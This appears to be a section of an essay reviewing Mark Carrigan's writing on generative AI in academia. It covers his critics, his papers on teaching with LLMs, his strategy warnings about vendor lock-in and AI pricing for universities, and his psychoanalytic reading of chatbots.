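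Even Carrigan finds some cases hard to judge. In *Four Ways to Use LLMs as a writing partner*, he describes sitting down tired one evening, short of his word count, and giving Claude a passage he had started, hoping it would help him continue. Claude returned four suggestions, two of which mostly repeated what he had written. He quoted a third, that AI should be "a catalyst for your own ideas", and built the rest of the section around it. He concedes that the writing depended on Claude but maintains that it is still his. His claim is defensible because he shows the reader exactly what Claude contributed, though few academics will be so open.

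Carrigan worries more about AI systems that act with less discussion. In *Towards an ontology of LLMs in the workplace* (2024), he compares chatbots with copilots, which suggest the next sentence or line of code, and agents, which carry out whole tasks. In education, he is more concerned about agents than copilots, largely because people stop defining for themselves the work they hand over.

### Objections to the book

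In a review essay on the book, Milan Stürmer asked who is able to draw Carrigan's distinction between thinking with an LLM and letting it think for you. The passage Carrigan quotes in *A review essay on Generative AI for Academics* suggests that the distinction may be much clearer to people who learned to read, write and do research before LLMs were common. Unlike a professor who spent years struggling through drafts, a student who has always had a chatbot may have nothing to compare its help with. Stürmer adds that people may acquire and keep these skills through the kinds of reading and writing that LLMs could displace, in which case thinking with LLMs would gradually remove the ability it depends on. Stürmer leaves this as an open question.

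According to the essay, Stürmer shared much of Carrigan's enthusiasm in principle but could not get the same value out of chatbots, and wondered how far to change established working habits to suit them. Academics without permanent jobs might not have that choice.

When Carrigan posted the extract in August 2025, he thanked Stürmer for a "thought provoking and insightful" essay but did not respond to its argument there. *Conversational agents can be sponsors of literacy* (2024), a post he had written a year earlier, comes close to answering it. A "sponsor of literacy", a term he takes from the literacy researcher Deborah Brandt, is anyone or anything that helps people learn to write, or holds them back, and benefits from doing so, such as a supervisor or journal editor. Carrigan thought Claude had become one for him. If chatbots can help people acquire a writer's skills, people don't need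 to have all those skills before they use one.

But the same post also supports Stürmer. Carrigan says that he took to chatbots for "fairly idiosyncratic reasons", including his long experience as a blogger, and that their open-ended character makes them hard to use. A first-year student has no such experience. Carrigan's evidence is mostly about himself, and Stürmer already accepts that the distinction works for users like him. The objection still stands, and settling it would take research on people who learned to write with LLMs. Carrigan and Stürmer wrote two book reviews together in 2023 and are now writing a book, *The Platform Learns to Speak*.

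Glessmer, who blogs about oceanography and teaching, liked the book, but the most important lesson Glessmer took from it was to think very carefully before starting to use generative AI at all. Glessmer would not delegate writing or artwork to it, and wondered whether every academic needs to become proficient, given the environmental impact. This goes against Carrigan's claim, in *Generative AI for Academics is out next week* (2024), that refusing to engage isn't viable while universities are building these tools into their systems. Glessmer also sees a problem with opting out, because the people most critical of AI use it least and their views are then missing from decisions about it.

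A harsher critic, in Velcro City's *help us elaborate upon what we are trying to say*, thinks Carrigan is too generous about his colleagues. Carrigan loves writing, the critic argues, but plenty of academics find it a miserable obstacle, and they were passing it on to junior researchers or buying papers from paper mills long before ChatGPT. The critic expects the pressure to publish to override careful use of AI unless universities change what they reward. The critic was responding to a second book, on writing with care in the age of LLMs, which Carrigan had just abandoned and released as blog posts. Carrigan explained that seeing how fast his potential output was growing had made him want to write less and better. That decision was easier for a Senior Lecturer with a long list of books than it would be for somebody on a one-year contract.

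Carrigan takes the pressure to publish seriously. According to a review by Tom Redshaw, he predicts a "coming crisis of scholarly publishing" in the book's last chapter, with spam books, spam articles and single studies split into several papers. His remedy is for academics to talk openly about how they use AI and develop their own norms, independently of university rules. Carrigan quoted the review in *Lovely review of Generative AI for Academics* (2026) and said he felt "a bit conflicted" about the book a year on. He conceded a good deal to the critics by now describing this kind of reflection as necessary but not sufficient.

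### A warning about elite universities

The week before the book came out, Carrigan gave a bleaker version of the argument to Inside Higher Ed, an American news site. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had announced a medieval literature course with an AI-generated textbook, which a company called Kudu had made from the professor's course materials. It would cost students $25, compared with nearly $200 for the texts in earlier versions of the course. Carrigan said in an email that AI replacing professors was not "an immediate threat". He feared a gradual transfer of tasks that would change what it means to be an academic. Without clear professional norms, he said, human scholarship could become "increasingly confined to elite institutions", while financial pressure led the rest of the sector to automate.

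The UCLA case doesn't fit this prediction neatly, because UCLA is an elite institution. But Zrinka Stahuljak, the professor teaching the course, said the textbook would free her to spend class time reading and arguing with students. A poorer university could buy the same textbook and cut the class time. Carrigan offered no evidence that this was happening, and his comment is best read as a guess about how budgets would shape the use of AI.

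### Two papers on teaching

In 2025 Carrigan turned from academics' own use of LLMs to the place of LLMs in teaching. His first paper on the subject, "A typology of bureaucratic education tools", written with Morten Hansen, appeared in the *British Journal of Sociology of Education* in June. In this conceptual paper, they compare LLMs with more traditional educational tools by the kinds of relationship each makes possible with the learner. They challenge the sales pitch that generative AI can give every student individual teaching at low cost.

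Hansen and Carrigan conclude that the appeal of ChatGPT lies in its "seemingly endless mutability". It appears to change to suit whoever is using it. In *A relational sociology of large language models in education*, Carrigan (2025) summarises the danger, which is that the tool changes instead of the learner. A student stuck on a page of a printed textbook has to reread it, look something up or ask a classmate, because the page will not get any easier. A chatbot will rephrase the explanation until she is comfortable, and she may stop there without having learned to read the original. Hansen and Carrigan therefore defend "dumb" and static tools, which do some teaching because they don't adapt. Researchers could test this argument by comparing what students can do afterwards without the chatbot.

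Kahn, Carrigan and four colleagues published the second paper, *Teacher agency and generative artificial intelligence*, in October 2025. Unlike the first, it uses data, from a research-intensive UK university where students were making extensive use of LLMs. According to Carrigan, the study used a sequential mixed-methods design, combining quantitative and qualitative research in successive stages. The paper defines agency much as Archer would, in terms of deliberation.

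They found that teachers often did not know how their students were using LLMs and were reluctant to ask. According to the summary in Glessmer (2025), *Currently reading Kahn et al. (2025)*, teachers expected students to tell them what they wanted to hear, and worried about their power over those students. Teachers also thought that students used LLMs much more than students thought their peers did. Many teachers were uncomfortable discussing the subject even with colleagues. Some showed what Archer called fractured reflexivity, worrying about LLMs without doing anything about them.

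Teachers and students also disagreed about whether LLMs helped. Teachers felt that arguments, use of evidence and presentation all got worse, while students generally believed that their work improved. The teachers' view may be skewed, because they said they could not always tell which work involved an LLM. They would tend to notice the clumsy cases and give the student full credit for the good ones.

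Kahn, Carrigan and their colleagues want teachers and students to talk more, and teachers to respond together instead of each adapting alone. They acknowledge that the uncertainty LLMs create is a reason for these conversations but also makes them harder to have. They point out that an LLM tends to match its user's specialised vocabulary, so experts can get things out of it that beginners can't. If that is right, a paper Carrigan co-wrote gives Stürmer's objection some support.

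## A strategy for universities, 2026

### From AI Fellow to Associate Dean

In a 2025 paper, Carrigan and Kahn asked teachers to respond to LLMs together, which is hard to arrange unless someone has the job of organising it. Carrigan has had two such jobs at the University of Manchester, first as an AI Fellow and now as Associate Dean for Digital Education in the Faculty of Humanities. The university's *Join us for the launch of 'The AI Crisis in Higher Education'* gives his full title as Associate Dean for Teaching, Learning and Student Experience (Digital Education).

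Carrigan says this second role continually tests his thinking about assessment, AI integration and strategy against practical work. It must be a good test of some ideas, since a dean who asks departments to redesign their exams soon learns which departments refuse. But the job doesn't provide the years or the comparison needed to find out whether students learn more from the new exams. The role also gives him a stake in the answer, because he now has to help carry out the kind of advice he gives.

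### Three trends

Carrigan summarizes his strategy in a May 2026 post, *The three structural trends shaping the AI crisis in higher education*. He describes three changes that are largely outside universities' control and works out what universities should do about them.

Carrigan thinks using AI takes less and less deliberation, or, in Archer's terms, that "the space for reflexivity is diminishing". In 2023 he told readers to write prompts at least a paragraph long, which made them work out what they wanted. Chatbots now need much less explanation. Companies are also building automation into the programs people already use, so a student writing an essay may get an offer to finish her paragraph without asking for one. He adds that wearable AI blurs the boundary between the person and the technology.

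In *Generative AI for Academics*, Carrigan valued dictating to ChatGPT mainly because it made him put his ideas into words. If the tools no longer need many words, much of that benefit disappears, and people who still want it have to make an effort that the product is designed to spare them. But the post gives no evidence about how habits are changing, and someone who spends less time on the prompt could spend more on checking the answer.

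The next change is in the AI industry's finances. Carrigan expects the investment boom to end either with the bubble bursting, in anything from a "correction" to a systemic crisis, or with the big AI companies selling shares to the public. Either way, investors would look harder at whether the companies can make a profit. He thinks many firms would probably fail, so a university that relied on a small start-up could lose its supplier. He also says pricing will "without a doubt" change significantly. That is too confident, because private investors might keep covering the losses for several more years.

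Carrigan thinks the financial crisis in UK higher education will keep getting worse, and that the sector will find it very hard to renegotiate its funding while economic and ecological shocks continue. Universities sell degrees partly on the promise of a better job. If graduates stop getting that advantage, he expects courses that depend on the promise to struggle quickly.

Carrigan first advises universities to put off AI commitments they can't easily reverse, because nobody knows what AI will cost after a crash or a round of share offerings. Otherwise, they risk being locked in to a supplier that then raises its prices or cuts its service.

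An invented example shows how this could happen. A university licenses a chatbot for 40,000 staff and students at £20 each, or £800,000 a year. Over three years, lecturers rewrite their modules around it and the IT department connects it to other systems. The supplier then raises the price to £35, which adds £600,000 a year. A rival still charges £20, but moving would cost £1 million in retraining and rebuilding. Switching would pay for itself in less than two years, but a university that can barely balance this year's budget may well stay. The sector's financial crisis therefore makes lock-in more likely. Carrigan had made much the same argument about Bluesky, where academics who left would lose their followers.

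Carrigan sees very little prospect of saving the existing assessment system, even in the medium term, and says universities urgently need to begin reforming it. "Assessment security" means making sure that students did the work themselves, which assumes that someone can separate what they did with technology from what they did without it. He thinks this won't be possible once AI is part of everything students write with.

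He overstates this for exams. A supervised exam on paper still separates the two, and invigilators can ban smart glasses much as they ban phones. His claim is more convincing for essays, dissertations and other work that students write at home over several weeks. The post doesn't explain the difficult part, which is what should replace them.

Carrigan's last warning is about a "dash for productivity", in which a university short of money automates quickly, locks itself into an unreliable system and pays more later. This could also make its degrees look less trustworthy. He expects critics of universities to start complaining about "ChatGPT degrees" as well as "woke degrees". But reforming assessment takes a lot of staff time, and the universities most tempted to automate have the least to spare.

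### *The AI Crisis in Higher Education*

Lock-in is also central to *The AI Crisis in Higher Education: A Strategic Proposal*, Carrigan's short open-access book of 2026. The University of Manchester Library launched it as an open educational resource (teaching material that anyone can use for free), and it is on the university's Pressbooks site. The notes to *The AI crisis in universities … and what we might do about it*, the 15 November episode of the podcast Education Technology Society, credit the book to "University of Manchester Press", probably by mistake.

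Stephen Downes, a Canadian who writes about online learning, comments on the 63-page book in *The AI Crisis in Higher Education* (2026). He describes the book's core danger as the point where a university can't do without AI and its providers start raising prices and restricting capacity. Downes says Carrigan attributes this to universities lacking the institutional capacity to respond to change. Carrigan's remedy is to "keep building institutional capacity while the ground shifts beneath our feet".

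In the passage Downes quotes, Carrigan says that "both agendas" have often missed this. Downes doesn't identify them, but in his 2026 posts Carrigan criticises two that would fit, one to protect the existing assessment system from AI and the other to give everyone access to AI tools. A university can pursue either largely by buying something, such as detection software or a site licence, without changing how it works.

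Downes lists several measures, including learning networks, discussion forums, distributed governance, professional development, learning designers who are ready for LLMs, and the deployment of technology. Carrigan wants to connect staff training to the groups academics already form around a discipline or a shared problem. A historian who suspects chatbots are writing her students' source analyses could work out a response with other historians, who set similar assignments. This would be more useful to her than a general training session on prompting. Distributed governance presumably means such groups would share in decisions that senior managers might otherwise make alone. Learning designers, who help academics plan their courses, would need to know enough about LLMs to help with the new assignments.

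The forums address a problem Carrigan and his colleagues had already found in the study with Kahn, where many teachers were uncomfortable discussing LLMs even with one another. The Education Technology Society notes suggest that many of the problems AI causes in universities might be described as "a crisis in trust", which fits that finding. A forum alone may not solve the problem, because teachers who don't want to admit what they don't know can stay away.

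Downes mostly summarises and doesn't object to any of this. But networks, forums and training all take staff time, and Carrigan expects universities to be increasingly short of money. His measures could also increase the dependence he fears, because a faculty that gets better at using LLMs will probably use them for more of its teaching. He could reply that staff who know exactly what they need from a tool can replace it more easily. That seems right as long as several suppliers sell similar tools.

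### AI tools for every undergraduate

In October 2026 Carrigan responded to the Future Jobs Roadmap from Universities UK, which represents the country's universities. The roadmap called for AI tools to be accessible to all undergraduates. In *Buying enterprise AI is not a magic wand*, Carrigan (2026) objects to the idea that universities can solve the problem with enterprise AI, meaning products they license for all their staff or students. He quotes the roadmap at length, though, and calls its case "pretty reasonable" in its own terms.

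According to that case, employers said AI was reshaping graduate jobs rather than replacing them, and they wanted graduates who could think critically about it. The share of students who said their university provided AI tools had risen from 9% to 38% in two years, but access was still uneven. Universities UK did not want cost to keep any student from hands-on experience. It planned to work with Jisc, which provides digital services to UK universities, to make the tools affordable through sector agreements. It also wanted every course to have an "AI trailblazer" among its teaching staff, and students to learn the limitations of AI as well as its uses.

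Carrigan asks whether there is any evidence that cost is keeping students from up-to-date AI. He says the real inequality is between students who pay for unrestricted use of the best models and those who rely on free versions. This describes the problem more accurately but doesn't weaken the proposal much. A student who reaches the limit of her free account the night before a deadline has less access because of cost, which is close to Universities UK's concern.

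His objection about money is stronger. He and Richard Whittle of the University of Salford expect AI pricing to shift, and if they are right, a commitment to unrestricted use of the leading models could overwhelm universities' IT budgets. Even an affordable licence uses money that could have paid for something else, such as smaller seminar groups. Carrigan wants supporters of the purchase to show that it matters more than whatever it displaces. He doesn't discuss whether sector agreements could keep the price down, although Universities UK proposed them for that purpose.

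He also doubts that access will make students "AI-ready". Students with a login still have to learn to recognise when an LLM's answer is wrong, and somebody has to design and fund that teaching. He can't see how one trailblazer on each course would achieve this. He thinks buying a product could even set universities back, by polarising staff and students and taking money and energy away from teaching. He admits that "giving AI to the students" is a crude summary of the other side, and it omits the roadmap's points about critical thinking. But buying a licence is much easier than changing teaching, so his worry about which part universities will act on is reasonable.

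Similar doubts appeared elsewhere that year. Times Higher Education's *Caution urged over blanket roll-out of AI to staff and students* (2026) reported in July that several universities had committed to giving everyone access to AI, and that an expert wanted a more nuanced approach. In the United States, Roberto Rey Agudo argued in *What Does AI Leadership Even Mean?* (2026) that buying an institutional subscription and publishing a think piece hardly counts as leadership. His employer, Dartmouth College, had made news with its own AI plans that autumn.

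*Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In* (Smith, 2026) proposes a middle course between buying AI quickly and waiting a long time. Tom Smith shares Carrigan's fear that a purchase can gradually determine how a whole institution works. But he thinks that universities need to provide AI, partly because students' access otherwise depends on what they can afford, and that governance can keep universities free to change supplier. Education ministers at a UNESCO meeting in Paris that September had called for data in educational AI systems to remain portable. Some institutions had already decided not to wait. The University of New South Wales in Sydney, for example, had announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to more than 80,000 students and staff.

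Carrigan's argument about Bluesky suggests a reply to Smith, which is that a right to leave isn't much use if leaving is impractical. Even if a university could take its data with it, it could not take the modules and habits that staff had built around the product. But a university that starts with a small contract and an exit plan will learn what people actually use AI for, instead of waiting and having to guess.

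### Will prices go up?

Carrigan's case for delay relies heavily on his forecast that prices will rise, and the events of autumn 2026 give it mixed support. In November, Anthropic held a roadshow to present its planned share offering to possible investors. A share offering by a big AI company is one of the two outcomes he described in May, but he expects the higher prices to come afterwards. In September, AI companies had been fighting a price war, so the evidence on prices so far goes against him.

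He could answer that companies often sell cheaply until their customers depend on them, and that lock-in begins with a price war. That may be true, but then falling prices and rising prices would both support the forecast. A better test will be what universities pay when they renew their first large contracts after the main AI companies have sold shares to the public. Competition, especially from models that universities can download and run themselves, could keep those prices down. A university's bill could also rise while prices fall, if its staff and students use AI much more.

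Universities are already worried about the cost of AI. In October 2026, Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* reported a sector-wide statement that education and research should be able to adapt to new technology without unnecessary disruption or additional fees. Uncertainty about prices is a good reason to avoid long contracts and expensive exits, whichever way prices move. It is a weaker reason to wait for prices to become clear, since they may not in a market that changes this quickly.

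### Why people turn to LLMs

In his newest research, Carrigan studies what people are doing when they turn to LLMs. According to the University of Manchester, he is training as a group analyst, a kind of psychotherapist who works with people in groups, and is studying how reliance, dependence and addiction occur in everyday use of social platforms and LLMs, particularly among young men.

Carrigan's long-term project is to bring psychoanalysis into Archer's realism. His university profile mentions the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and his own site adds Christopher Bollas, a more recent writer on psychoanalysis. Archer's theory seems to need such an addition, because her concept of internal conversation deals with reasons that people can put to themselves. Psychoanalysts also look for motives that people don't recognize. A student may sincerely say that she shows her drafts to a chatbot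 to save time, when she keeps going back because it never sounds disappointed in her.

The two approaches may not combine easily. Archer assumes that people know what they care about, while a psychoanalyst will often doubt it. Carrigan will need some way to decide when to believe a person's own account and when to look for motives the person may not recognize.

In *Are LLMs hysterics?*, Carrigan applies psychoanalytic ideas to the chatbots themselves. Bollas's book on hysteria made him think that LLMs behave rather like clinical hysterics, though he doesn't mean this literally, because they have no psychic structure. He sees three similarities: an LLM is organised around what the other person wants, what it says bears no trace of a body, and its words serve more to produce an effect than to express a meaning it already had. He thinks anyone would see these traits as pathological in a human,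 and calls even better-adjusted models, such as Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet, "fundamentally somewhat maladjusted entities".

The most useful of these similarities is the wish to please, but Carrigan and Hansen had already described it without clinical language when they wrote that ChatGPT appears to change to suit its user. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people like, which explains much of this behaviour without reference to hysteria. The comparison may be more helpful for thinking about the user, who gets a conversation without anyone else's wishes getting in the way.

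Carrigan is also drawn to an account of LLMs that has much less to do with minds. In *The most important book about LLMs that currently exists*, Carrigan (2025) recommends Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines*, which he found dense and at times frustrating but more original than anything else he had read on the subject. He quotes Henry Farrell, who takes the book to show that language can exist as a system independent of its users and can produce new combinations by itself. Carrigan says he is still working this out, but suggests that LLMs are infrastructure that lets people prompt this system directly, and describes the result as "creativity without intentionality". The idea should appeal to a critical realist, who already believes that structures have powers of their own. It is harder to reconcile with talk of hysterics, even as a metaphor.

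In these writings, Carrigan mostly describes dangers to universities and to people who use chatbots. In *Interview with Inside Higher Education about AI text books*, he repeats his 2024 warning about automation and elite universities. That warning and his remark about maladjusted models don't show what he thinks about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or the risk of human extinction.

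His site also lists *The Platform Learns to Speak*, his book with Stürmer, as forthcoming. The title suggests that they will treat LLMs as a new kind of platform. If so, they will have to extend the theory in *Platform and Agency*, where platforms affect deliberation mainly by interrupting it and giving people too much to consider. A chatbot can also take part in the deliberation and suggest what to decide.
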